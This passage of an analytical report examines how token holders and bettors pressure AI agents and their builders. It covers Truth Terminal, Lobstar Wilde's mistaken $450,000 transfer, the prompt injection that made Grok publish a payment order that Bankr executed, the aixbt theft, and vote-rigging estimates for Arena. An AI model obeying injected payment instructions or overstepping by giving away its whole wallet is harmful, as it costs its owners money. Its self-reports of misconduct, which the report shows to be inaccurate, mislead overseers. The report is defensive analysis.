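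His approval of drafts gave less protection as the bot received more replies. According to The Defiant, he complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and said he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. A reviewer in that position can still reject every draft, but he can't pick a good one because the replies have already affected them all.

On 21 October, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, according to IQ.wiki. This was worth about $1 million at the price a few days later. He said he wouldn't trade on what he knew about the bot, and that he kept his holdings low "to prevent my own incentives getting overly captured by greed". By Blockworks' count, he and the bot together held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts.

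The gifts gave the person who approved the posts a reason to approve more posts about GOAT, whatever the senders intended. If he received tokens before 11 October, they could have affected his decision on the endorsement; otherwise, they could have affected only later decisions. He says he had no part in creating the token.

Other holders had less influence over the bot, but there were many of them, and replying on X was free. The ten largest holders owned only about 10% of the token supply.

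### The rush that followed

GOAT's rise gave everyone with a token a reason to get the bot's attention. Within two weeks, the bot's wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most with no real value, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* (2024). The article compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who looks up its contents sees the name of every token in it. Sending tokens was therefore cheap advertising even if the bot never mentioned them.

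Some people went further and searched the logs of the original Claude conversations, where they found an outline for a token called SCOOP. They created the token and sent the bot the share of the supply specified in the outline. That share was briefly worth more than $7 million and then $4.4 million, which made it the bot's largest holding. The bot couldn't yet sign transactions, so it could not have sold any of the tokens itself.

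Some observers thought the bot had manipulated people into making it rich. The newsletter amistrongeryet quotes a viral post making this claim and replies that the episode is a story about crypto. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) calls it an illustration of hyperstition, a fiction that comes true because people act on it. The evidence favours the newsletter's reading. The bot's posts did give someone the idea for GOAT, but the pressure to promote the token came from people who held it, and hundreds of other tokens arrived that the bot had never written about.

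GOAT nearly meets all three parts of the test for manipulation pressure. CoinDesk and The Defiant both report that the people urging the bot on held the token, though neither links a specific X account to a specific wallet. The attempts to influence the bot were public. It is harder to show that they changed what the bot did, because it was writing about Goatseus Maximus before the token existed and would probably have continued anyway.

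However, the endorsement named the token's ticker and its blockchain. The model can't have had either detail when it began the joke, so somebody must have supplied them, most likely the holders in their replies. Those replies probably turned a running joke into an advertisement.

In 2026 GOAT still trades, at about 1% of its peak price. CoinMarketCap lists about 75,900 holders, nearly twice the number of wallets in late October 2024, with an average holding of roughly $250. Another endorsement would still benefit them, but only slightly.

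Many people also trade perpetual futures on GOAT, which never expire and let traders bet that its price will rise or fall. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* puts daily trading in these futures at 28 times the trading in the token itself. A trader who bets on a fall would profit if Truth Terminal disowned the token, so the bot can now face pressure from both sides.

### Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced that he had given an AI agent $50,000 worth of SOL and an X account. The agent was to turn the SOL into $1 million and document its progress on X. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* adds that he built it with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, and preferred to give agents desires rather than prohibitions. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR without asking. They named the agent's wallet as the recipient of the creator fees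 and sent it 5% of the supply.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, recounts the rest in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. People replied to the agent begging for money, and it fell into a pattern of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to one of them with a mocking comment. On 22 February a user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle with tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR as usual, but then sent him everything in the wallet, some 52.4 million tokens.

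In a post that ForkLog (2026) quotes, the agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars, while other reports put it at $441,000 to $450,000. The recipient sold within about 15 minutes and got around $40,000, or 9% to 16% of those figures.

The gap comes from how a liquidity pool works. Suppose the pool held 5.2 million LOBSTAR and $44,000. The price would be about $0.0085, so 52.4 million tokens would appear to be worth $443,000. But no seller can take out more dollars than the pool contains, and by the constant-product formula the whole sale would bring in about $40,000. These pool figures are hypothetical, though they fit the reports.

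GOAT's market value calls for the same caution, because its holders could never all have sold their tokens for a total of $800 million. An agent or operator who judges a gift of tokens by the quoted price may also greatly overestimate how generous it is.

The sale pushed the price down, but attention soon pushed it back up. Within 24 hours the token reached a market value of about $13 million, on $42 million of trading. The tokens the recipient had sold were later worth almost $550,000 on paper. The agent's wallet grew from $50,000 to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend, which SolanaFloor attributes to trading fees and renewed interest.

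### Accident, persuasion or stunt

Pash blames a malfunction. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name was longer than 200 characters, so he started a new session. The agent's identity files were still on disk, but the only record that strangers had given it 5% of the supply was in the lost conversation. It reread its old transcripts and picked up its habit of giving tokens away. After buying the $300 worth, it checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase.

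According to ForkLog, an X user instead suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from the software and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation, that the agent mistook its whole balance for its latest purchase, is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent exactly that balance. An error of three decimal places would have matched the balance only by coincidence.

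Persuasion explains only a small part of the transfer. The man's story may be why the agent chose him, but he asked for $320, and the agent was already giving similar sums to other people. He didn't ask for the other 52 million tokens. The agent joked in its reply about the uncle dying, which doesn't suggest that sympathy made it more generous.

A malfunction seems the most likely explanation, though traders speculated that the mistake was a publicity stunt. It did make money for the wallet and for people who kept their tokens, and Pash is the main source for what happened inside the agent's session. But his explanation is detailed and includes his own oversight, and a stunt that began by letting a stranger crash the price would have been risky. Blockchain records might show whether the recipient had dealt with the token's creators before, but not what the agent's software was doing.

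The transfer to treasure David does not meet the three-part test for manipulation pressure from a market. He had no known position in LOBSTAR, and his message would have made just as much sense if the token had never existed. The message did change what the agent did, but he sent it because he wanted a gift.

The creators' earlier gift is a better candidate for a source of manipulation pressure. If they kept tokens for themselves, which is common but not established by the reports, they gained whenever the agent bought LOBSTAR or posted about it, and it regularly did both. Without the token, the agent would have had to send SOL, or nothing, to people who begged it for money. The creators may not have needed to ask for anything, because an agent advertises its token each time it gives some away in public.

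### Grok, Bankr and the DRB token

Grok acquired its wallet because an X user asked the chatbot on 7 March 2025 to suggest a name for a token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched the token through Bankr, an AI trading assistant that carries out instructions written in posts on X. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that DRB reached a market value of $38 million within three days. People launched at least 16 more tokens in the same way.

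Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's wallet began to receive creator fees. Later on the day of the launch, a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ETH (Ethereum's currency) from those fees. Bankr responded by ignoring all instructions from Grok. Over the following week, the wallet received more than $600,000 in further fees.

Nobody at xAI managed this money. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. That rule is sensible for a person's account, but Grok's account replies to the public, so anyone who could get it to post the right words could act as the wallet's owner.

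On 4 May 2026 an attacker took three billion DRB from Grok's wallet. The attacker first sent the wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfers, then posted a disguised message that led Grok to publish a payment instruction, which Bankr's software carried out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) values the stolen DRB at $155,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's block on Grok should have prevented this, but 0xDeployer said the block had not carried over into a rewrite of the company's agent. Bankr had therefore known of the weakness for 14 months and had once fixed it.

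The attacker quickly sold the tokens, and DRB's price temporarily fell by 40%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Prompt Injection Attack Drains 200k From Grok Wallet*. Bankr said that 80% of the funds came back. The remaining 20%, or $31,000 to $40,000 at CryptoSlate's valuation, was still under discussion with DRB holders.

According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, a group called the DRB Task Force disputed the suggestion of a friendly settlement. It called the transfer theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after its community had identified him.

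The Task Force's description fits this attack better than steering for a market gain does. The attacker profited by taking the tokens, and would have profited as much by taking dollars. The attack also lowered the price of DRB, which a holder steering the agent would want to raise. A trader who had bet against DRB could have gained from the fall, but the reports mention no such bet.

The market still mattered because it funded the wallet. Launches of this kind pay part of the creator's fee in the new token, so Grok's account steadily accumulated DRB as people traded it, and nobody monitored the balance. Traders who never tried to influence Grok were in effect funding a reward for anyone who could.

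The attack fails the first part of the test because there is no evidence that the attacker held a position. There is little doubt that the attacker tried to manipulate Grok, although the attacker deleted the message and CryptoSlate could not examine it directly. The evidence that the manipulation changed what the agent did is stronger here than for GOAT, since Grok had no other reason to publish an order to pay that particular stranger.

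The naming of tokens in 2025 looks more like steering for profit. Someone who gets Grok to suggest a name can launch the token, buy first and advertise it as Grok's choice. The test as stated would miss this because the purchase comes after the request, even though the person may have planned it before asking. Others may have asked only out of curiosity, and their questions would look the same.

### The theft from aixbt

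It can be hard to tell whether a thief persuaded an agent or broke into its controls. On 18 March 2025, someone stole $100,000 from aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. The agent's account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. Its maintainer, known as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access.

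The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) helps reconcile the two accounts. The attacker got into the dashboard from which the team ran the agent and used malicious prompts to reach the wallet. The agent obeyed instructions that came through its operator's own channel, so filtering messages from the public would not have helped, and Marino and Juels' description of an injected command is only loosely accurate.

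The agent's own account was also unreliable. Protos notes that it seemed to give the total loss as only 30 ETH. A language model writes plausible text about its own conduct whether or not it has access to the facts, so an agent's post admitting it was fooled is weak evidence that anyone fooled it. The same caution applies to Lobstar Wilde's post about its mistake, although that transfer is recorded on the blockchain and Pash described the fault in detail.

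### Attempts that leave no record

These cases became known because the sums were large or the story was funny. They can't show how common the pressure is, because an agent ignoring a request to promote a token usually goes unreported.

Databases of AI incidents share this limitation. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok, *Incident 1556* (2026), draws on two articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects events automatically from the news. Its entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* classes the Lobstar Wilde transfer as an incident because it caused actual harm, which failed attempts do not.

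Of these cases, Truth Terminal's comes closest to showing how often attempts to get an agent to promote a token fail. People sent more than 300 tokens to its wallet, and the October 2024 reports describe it promoting or mentioning only GOAT and RUSSELL after people had pressed it to. These figures don't give a reliable success rate (two in 300 would be below 1%), because some senders wanted only the free advertising, others made many attempts, and hundreds of people had pitched tokens before the wallet filled up. Reporters may also have missed some of the bot's mentions of tokens.

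Even an exact count of Truth Terminal's posts would understate how easily people could get the model to promote a token. Ayrey's complaint about coin shilling implies that, at one point, every draft the model produced promoted one. If he rejected most of those drafts, the attempts to manipulate the model changed its output and failed only because he was checking it. An agent that posts without review might have published them all, so the rate at which such attempts succeeded on Truth Terminal's account would be a bad guide to other agents.

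Successful steering can also go unnoticed. Someone discovered the RUSSELL trade by comparing timestamps to the second, but a buyer who waited a day to sell would have looked like any other trader. Pressure on principals is even harder to detect, because a private message to an operator leaves no record on the blockchain.

To estimate how often steering works, researchers would need an operator's complete record of incoming messages, including those the agent ignored, and a way to match senders to wallets. Experimenters who plant text in an agent's memory can estimate this more easily because they send every message themselves and can count the failures.

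## Case reports: tokens attached to the people who build agents

Token holders who want to influence an AI agent can also try to influence the people who build it. In January 2026, traders launched tokens around three popular tools for running AI agents and urged the builders to collect a share of the trading fees. Peter Steinberger, who built OpenClaw, refused the money and nearly deleted his project. Steve Yegge, who built Gas Town, took nearly $300,000, praised the traders and backed away within days. Geoffrey Huntley, who devised the Ralph Wiggum loop, took the fees, spent some of them on the token and later sold tokens for about as much as he had received in fees. All three tokens lost more than 90% of their value.

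### OpenClaw and CLAWD

OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In late January it was called Clawdbot and was spreading fast. Strangers launched a token called CLAWD, and traders tried to get Steinberger to acknowledge it.

He gives his account in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. About every half-hour, someone spammed the project's server on Discord, a chat platform. On X, so many traders tagged him that he could barely find posts about the software. They sent him token addresses and pressed him to claim the fees, saying the money would help the project. He thought they were harming it by disrupting his work.

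Steinberger could afford to refuse, since he had sold an earlier software company and calls himself financially comfortable. He also didn't want to support what he describes as "the worst form of online harassment that I've experienced". The harassment continued after he refused. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw Founder Faces Backlash from Crypto Community*, traders accused him of failing to pump the token.

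CLAWD peaked at a market value of about $16 million, according to FastBull. It had already fallen to about $8 million when Steinberger stated publicly that he had never issued a token, never planned to and had no connection to this one. It then fell to under $800,000. This may not have been his first denial, because MEXC reports that a crypto researcher warned as early as 25 January that the token was unofficial and that Steinberger had denied any involvement.

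Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, meanwhile asked him to change the project's name because it sounded too much like "Claude". He chose Moltbot and opened two browser windows, one to rename the project's X account and one to move the old name to an empty account so nobody else could take it. Someone took the old name in the roughly five seconds between the two clicks. On GitHub, which hosts the code, he accidentally renamed his personal account and lost its old name within about 30 seconds. On npm, a site that distributes software packages, someone registered the main package name during the minute or so his upload took.

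The people who seized the X account used it to promote new tokens and spread malware. They didn't need CLAWD to rise, because a famous account is useful for advertising any token, so their actions were closer to theft than to steering.

Friends at GitHub and X helped him recover, which took a few hours at one company and about a day at the other. He says he was close to tears and nearly deleted everything, thinking "I did show you the future, you build it." He kept going because other contributors had put time into the project and had plans for it. The traders were not solely to blame, since he also mentions the days he had spent looking for a name and his dislike of the one he chose. But if he had deleted the project, CLAWD would probably have become worthless, so its holders came close to wiping out their own investment. Each holder could still gain by sending him one more message, regardless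 of the messages' combined effect on him.

He disliked "Moltbot" enough to rename the project again, and this time he prepared in secret. He and some contributors listed every account name they would need and made up decoys, while he watched X for leaks. He paid $10,000 for a business account on X so that he could claim an unused OpenClaw handle. He estimates that the secrecy alone took about ten hours of work. In the interview, he still wouldn't reveal the names he had rejected, because somebody would probably turn them into tokens.

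The Discord server's rules forbid any talk of finance or crypto. Such a broad rule is easy to enforce because moderators don't have to work out who holds a token and who is only curious. But it also applies to people with harmless reasons to raise the subject, such as a user who wants the assistant to track bitcoin payments.

The campaign failed to steer Steinberger, who never endorsed a token or took a fee. By the economists' inequality, it therefore did no harm, although he lost days of work to it. The attempts are well documented, but none of the reports links a particular message to a particular wallet.

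### How fees reach a builder who never asked

SolanaFloor's *Solana AI Meta Collapses as Developers Distance Themselves From Memecoins* reports that the traders who approached Yegge and Huntley routinely look through GitHub for promising projects, launch a token around one, then contact the developer about the fees. The launchpad Bags lets them name the developer's X account as the fee recipient without asking the developer. A 99% share of Bags's 1% fee is 99 cents for every $100 traded.

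Goedecke, in *Crypto grifters are recruiting open-source AI developers*, argues that the timing of the money matters. A developer who heard the plan before receiving any money might ask why these supporters don't simply donate, or whether they will lose their savings. Those questions are harder to ask when the account already holds tens of thousands of dollars. The launcher can also start the balance off with their own money, since trading $100,000 back and forth would put $990 in the developer's account.

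Goedecke thinks open-source AI developers make especially good targets because a few hundred thousand dollars is a lot of money to most of them, and their fans are technical enough to work out how to buy crypto. Bags' documentation has a section called "Did You Get Bagged?" that encourages recipients to share the coin.

Fees don't give the developer quite the same interests as the holders. Holders need the price to rise, but the developer earns as much from a sale as from a purchase. The fees therefore reward the developer for attracting attention, even through bad news that sets off heavy selling, at least until trading dries up.

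### Gas Town and GAS

Yegge's Gas Town coordinates 20 to 30 AI coding agents at once. According to the blog Alpha Insights, he at first took Bags' alerts about a token called GAS for phishing and ignored them for weeks. *Funding Open Source?* quotes a timeline by David Gerard in which Yegge wrote about the token less than 38 hours after its launch. If that timeline is correct, he can't have ignored the alerts for weeks.

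A LinkedIn commenter changed Yegge's mind by telling him that $49,000 in fees was waiting and that Huntley had already withdrawn $56,000 from a similar token, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Ralph and Gas Town* (2026) recounts. Huntley's acceptance made Yegge easier to recruit. According to Goedecke, Yegge wrote that he wouldn't have taken the offer seriously if Huntley hadn't accepted first.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
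|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Yegge releases Gas Town |
| 13 January, 13:00 | Someone launches GAS |
| 15 January, 02:45 | Yegge publishes a post praising the token's community |
| 16 January, morning | GAS peaks |
| 17 January | Yegge says he will spend less time among crypto traders on X, and GAS loses more than half its value within 24 hours |
| 19 January, about 05:00 | Yegge steps back from the community |
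| 19 January, 07:00 | The crash is over |

In his first post, *BAGS and the Creator Economy*, Yegge thanked the GAS community and called its taste "impeccable". He compared Bags to a stock market for finding promising creators instead of companies. He wrote that he was "not endorsing buying crypto", but was "very happy that people are doing it". He was also open about his financial interest: "Allow me to get richer just by telling you about it."

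yyctrader, in *GAS Tanks 90% After AI Dev ‘Steps Back’*, gives the token's peak as more than $60 million, although Matt Levine put it at about $40 million. Yegge's fees came to just under $300,000, which implies about $30 million of trading.

The traders then wanted more of his time than he was willing to give. On 17 January he said he would spend less time on X and more on building Gas Town, and many of them took this as a sign that he was leaving. Ansem, a well-known trader who had promoted GAS, offered to do the publicity for him: "just code brotha we'll bullpost for you". In his next post, Yegge expressed "sincere regrets" to the people who had funded him and admitted that the money "was hard to duck", but wrote that "Gas Town itself needs my full attention."

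The same post stated that he hadn't created GAS and didn't control its price or supply, and that the token gave no ownership in his work. All of this was also true when the price peaked. GAS fell 98%, to about $1.1 million.

SolanaFloor blames the fall largely on Yegge's statements and argues that his stock-market comparison had led buyers to believe they had equity. Gerard blames the launcher, who he says began selling at the peak, a day before Yegge said anything discouraging. Both probably contributed. Either way, Yegge's ordinary remark about how he planned to spend his week had become market news, and he apologised to people even though he had promised them nothing.

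The team behind RedwoodJS, an open-source web framework, went through the same cycle on a smaller scale. It reportedly claimed more than $100,000 in fees and thanked the community, and the token reached about $2.5 million. The team then announced that it did not endorse crypto and would never create a coin, and the token lost 96% of its value.

### Ralph and RALPH

The Ralph Wiggum loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, is a short script that repeatedly runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same task until it is done. Huntley came up with it in July 2025. Strangers launched the RALPH token in early January 2026 and assigned him 99% of the creator fees.

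At first he publicly turned them down. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the messages sounded like a scam to him and reminded him of the craze for digital collectibles five years earlier. He had never thought much of the industry. In 2022 he told *The Sydney Morning Herald* that the search for a use for crypto had turned up "extortion" (Capozzalo and Jaupi, 2026, *RALPH Plummets 90% After Dev 'Derisks'*).

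He said a conversation had persuaded him that crypto investors were "looking for real people doing good things in the world". He accepted the fees and soon reported that $300,000 had reached his bank account within seven days. His figure exceeds the $266,000 in total fees that Capozzalo and Jaupi found on Bags' listing about a week later, so he may have rounded up or counted other income.

Huntley went much further than Yegge. He spent fee income on RALPH, both to thank early buyers and to put more money into the pool. He described himself as a "walking, talking, financial instrument, an underlying", the finance term for the asset that determines what a derivative pays. The comparison is loose because no contract tied RALPH to anything Huntley did, but traders were clearly betting on his reputation, which he could affect with a single post.

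Buying the token also gave him a reason to want its price to rise, so outsiders no longer had to persuade him to care about it. He seems to have received part of the supply for free as well, much as Lobstar Wilde did.

On 22 January he sold roughly $300,000 of RALPH in three transactions, according to Capozzalo and Jaupi. AMBCrypto reports that he sold 7.68 million tokens for about $245,000. The price fell within hours from around $0.05 to below $0.01 and then to $0.0026, leaving RALPH with a market value of about $2.5 million.

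He had sold less than 1% of the supply. By the second count, he got an average of 3.2 cents per token. If he sold them all into a single constant-product pool, that average implies his sale pushed the price from 5 cents to about 2. Sales by other holders caused the rest of the drop, presumably because the person they were betting on had just cashed out.

Huntley called the sale "de-risking" and pointed out that he still held tokens. Critics replied that he had received his position for free and had little risk to reduce. One commentator concluded that the affair was a prank by a man who hated crypto, but the evidence for that is thin. Wallets linked to Huntley still held about 3% of the supply, worth about $1.5 million on paper before the crash and about $75,000 after it, so a prank would have cost him most of that paper value.

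### Funding software or buying endorsements

Supporters of these tokens point out that a lot of important software depends on volunteers. A reader commenting on *Funding Open Source?* gave the example of sudo, a basic security tool on Unix computers. Its only maintainer has worked on it for more than 30 years and lost his sponsor in 2024. Venture capital is one alternative, but investors want equity and progress reports. Huntley said several had asked him for meetings and he saw a "conflict". He hoped the fees would pay for "truly independent research", published freely. Neither he nor Yegge had to give up any control to get the money.

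But buying a token is an inefficient way to support anyone. A fan who buys $100 of GAS sends Yegge 99 cents and spends the rest on a token that does nothing in the software. *Funding Open Source?* roughly estimates, without showing a calculation, that GAS buyers lost about $3 million, with 90% going to the promoters and 10% to Yegge. The estimated loss is far below the token's peak value of $60 million because, as with LOBSTAR, most of that value existed only on paper.

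The money also goes to people who are already famous. Crypto Valley Journal writes that the model is unlikely to work for unknown developers and calls the payments "a windfall, not a business model". The maintainer of a dull but essential tool might attract no traders.

After the crash, Ansem suggested that such tokens need more structure, and SolanaFloor argues that holders should have clear economic rights if a project succeeds. Those rights would address the complaint that holders carry all the risk, but they would also give holders a legitimate claim on the developer. Huntley liked not having investors because it left him free of such claims.

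The more serious objection is that the fees exist to buy an endorsement. Levine suggests that they also make the token look more closely connected to the project. None of the reports describes an agreement, but no agreement was needed, because Yegge could see that each post would earn him money.

Huntley's case best supports this objection, because he rejected the token before the fees accumulated and praised it afterwards. He credits a conversation for the change, and people do change their minds for good reasons, but he would find it hard to tell how much the money had influenced him. Both men did disclose the fees, and Huntley warned readers that crypto was volatile. Goedecke says commenters on his essay disagreed about whether the developers were victims or perpetrators, and he thinks it depends on the case.

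### Whether the software changed

Each builder's choice had a drawback. Steinberger refused and had no stake in the price, but the messages continued. Yegge accepted and gained an audience that expected him to stay, and he left it within days. Huntley ended up with a large position that he couldn't reduce without hurting the token's other holders. These cases don't establish that refusal brings the worst harassment. OpenClaw was far more popular than the average open-source project, and Levine mentioned only some emails when he refused the fees from a token based on his joke.

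The tokens changed what these people said and how they spent their time, but there is little sign that the tokens changed how the software worked. An Anthropic employee had turned the Ralph loop into an official Claude Code plugin in late 2025, before the RALPH token existed, so holders could influence what Huntley said about the technique but not what the plugin did.

Gas Town didn't acquire any feature that required GAS, and Yegge stepped away from the traders to keep working on the code. He had predicted that their money would help make Gas Town "a big success this year", but by August 2026 he had declared it a failure, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He had only used Gas Town to build itself, and he mainly blamed Claude Opus 4.7, a new version of the model it ran on, which kept trying to tinker with Gas Town instead of starting on real work. The quoted passage mentions other problems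 too, but not the token.

OpenClaw changed its name because of Anthropic's complaint, not because of CLAWD. The stolen npm package name is more worrying, because whoever controls a package name can send their own code to people who install it. *Funding Open Source?* describes a similar attack from 2018. The attackers offered to take over event-stream, a widely used package, from its volunteer maintainer, then added code that stole cryptocurrency. Malicious code in OpenClaw could do more damage, since many users give the assistant access to their files and messages. Steinberger doesn't say whether anyone installed a tampered copy.

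## Betting contracts on what AI systems and people will do

Someone who holds a token wants attention for it, and almost any mention will do. An event contract, by contrast, specifies which act triggers a payout and by when. For some contracts about AI, the easiest way to meet the terms doesn't involve the AI.

### An AI agent that sues

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, traders on Polymarket could bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, shows $663,000 of volume from 1,372 traders, an average of about $480 each.

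The terms required only that someone file a lawsuit against a human in a US court and that the filing identify the plaintiff as an AI agent associated with Moltbook. The filing counted even if the court didn't accept that software can sue or a judge later dismissed the case. A human could file on the agent's behalf as long as the papers clearly named the agent as the plaintiff. The terms excluded demand letters, arbitration and humans posing as agents.

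A bettor could therefore set up their own agent, register it on Moltbook and sue a friend in its name, without persuading anyone else's agent. This would be outcome manipulation by the agent's own principal, and the agent wouldn't have to do anything.

Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reported that the price of a Yes contract rose from 19 to 45 cents in one day, and that traders had noticed that any filing, whatever its merit, might win the bet. Suppose, hypothetically, that the court fee is $400 and a filing raises the chance of a Yes settlement to 95%. Each contract bought at 19 cents then gains 76 cents on average by the steering inequality, so the filer needs about 530 contracts, costing about $100, to cover the fee. Buying would push the price up, but a filer who bought 1,000 contracts would still profit on average unless those purchases raised the price by more than 72 cents.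 At 45 cents, the filer would need 800 contracts, which cost $360.

The expected penalty is harder to estimate. Judges can fine people who file frivolous suits, and a prosecutor might treat an undisclosed bet as part of a fraud. But a bettor with several thousand contracts could accept a fair amount of that risk.

Bettors could also profit without a lawsuit. Someone who bought at 19 cents and sold at 45 made 26 cents per contract, and a convincing rumour might have been enough to move the price. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes a viral post in which an agent claimed to have sued its owner for unpaid overtime and emotional distress. Such posts were weak evidence, since Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found that many of the most popular posts about the site were fake, and Fortune (2026) reported that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent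 or a person. A security researcher had obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. A forged post that raised the price would be manipulation, though nobody has shown that a bettor wrote one.

In the last trades in Struct's record, Yes sold for 99.9 cents. One account paid about $3,330 for 3,337 contracts, for a maximum profit of $3.34. People rarely accept a return like that unless they think the outcome is settled. Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026) reported on 1 February, when the contract was days old, that the price had already reached 100%.

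However, there appears to be no public report of how the contract settled, or of a court filing that met its terms, so it is unclear who sued, if anyone did, and whether that person held contracts. Many people had positions, according to the trading record, and the contract's terms made winning inexpensive, but neither fact is evidence that anyone tried to bring about the outcome.

The price was also a poor guide to AI agents' behaviour. A trader who expected some bettor to file a suit should have been willing to pay 45 cents even if they were certain that no agent would ever sue on its own. But Yellow read the price as a sign of unease about autonomous agents, and Wallstreetcn asked whether such agents had opened "Pandora's box".

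### Which company has the best model

Contracts on which company has the best AI model attract more money, and exchanges often list new ones. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) puts the volume of Polymarket's end-of-month version at more than $3.7 million. Struct lists $1.96 million on Anthropic alone for the end of June 2026, and $141,000 on whether a particular Claude model would be the best on 13 June.

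These contracts, like Kalshi's weekly ones, settle on Arena's ranking. According to Castle, a bot-detection company, the year-end contract pays out on the company whose model ranks highest on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then names the models.

A simplified version of such a ranking shows how few votes might matter. Under the rating formula used in chess, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, so a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time. If the second-placed model is two points behind and has won half of its 20,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, about 116 extra wins would close the gap. A newly released model in the same position with 3,000 votes would need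 about 17.

The voter can't choose which models appear, though. If the site paired 200 models at random, each would appear in 1% of pairs, so 116 wins would take roughly 11,600 prompts. The voter also has to recognise the model from its answer. In a small, informal test, Castle asked variations of "What is the best way to win on Polymarket?" and found that Google's answers tended to open with the word "Winning", while Claude's had a noticeably different structure. Arena reveals the names after every vote, so each attempt gives the voter another labelled example to learn from. The voter can also skip any pair where the model is hard to identify.

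Castle also summarises two papers on the problem. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* simulated attacks using 1.7 million past votes, and some strategies improved a model's rank with only a few hundred additional votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about 1,000 votes could distort a simulated leaderboard with weak protection. The researchers behind the second paper then worked with Arena on defences such as logins, rate limits and detection of malicious users. Neither paper establishes what rigging Arena would cost today, because both attacks were simulated and the defences raise the cost.

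Faking votes could be worthwhile even at a fairly high cost. If each successful fake vote cost $10, 1,000 would cost $10,000. A trader whose votes raised the chance of winning from 20% to 70% would recover that with 20,000 contracts. Rigging the ranking this way would corrupt the settlement.

Alethea, which sells monitoring of online disinformation, thinks Arena's design makes direct vote-rigging difficult. It expects people instead to trade on early knowledge of a release, or to publish videos and posts that change what other bettors believe. Each company emphasises the threat that its own product addresses, so their disagreement is weak evidence about which threat is more likely.

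As evidence, Alethea counted online mentions between October 2025 and April 2026. It found 13,700 mentions of the performance of Google's Gemini, 26% of them negative, and 8,000 mentions of Anthropic, 3,900 of them positive and 847 negative. Hostile talk about Gemini and praise for Anthropic both surged when betting was heaviest. Alethea doesn't claim that the betting caused the talk. A simpler explanation is that a new model or an outage makes people both post and bet.

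The closest thing to a live test is a June 2026 Kalshi contract on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would have a number-one song on Spotify's US chart by the end of the month. Traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. One of his songs then jumped to the top of the daily chart, and Kalshi settled the contract as Yes. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Castle estimates that winners could have made about 20 times their stake. Nobody has publicly linked the streams to a bettor, and there is no evidence that Todd or his team were involved.

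Spotify caught the fraud, but too late to affect the payout. A contract that settles on Arena's ranking at noon on a particular day has the same weakness, because fake votes only need to survive until noon. Castle suggests delaying settlement while the source is still checking for fraud, and limiting the size of a market to less than an attack would cost. Settling on an average over several weeks would also help if fake votes are expensive to keep up. A longer average helped with Polymarket's Bitcoin contract.

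### Staff who trade on confidential plans

Employees of AI companies can win these bets without rigging a ranking, because they often know what is coming. In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee over trades on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff that the person had used confidential OpenAI information in connection with Polymarket or similar sites. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades. According to Gizmodo, the company also reminded staff that its ban on using confidential information for personal gain covers prediction markets.

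There may have been other insider trades. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as likely to reflect inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 new wallets that together staked more than $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser, and a wallet that bet on Sam Altman's return as chief executive.

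These patterns are suggestive, but a search through years of trades for well-timed wins will turn up some that were lucky. Outsiders can also learn of a launch through leaks. One person can open many wallets, so 60 wallets could belong to 60 insiders or only a few.

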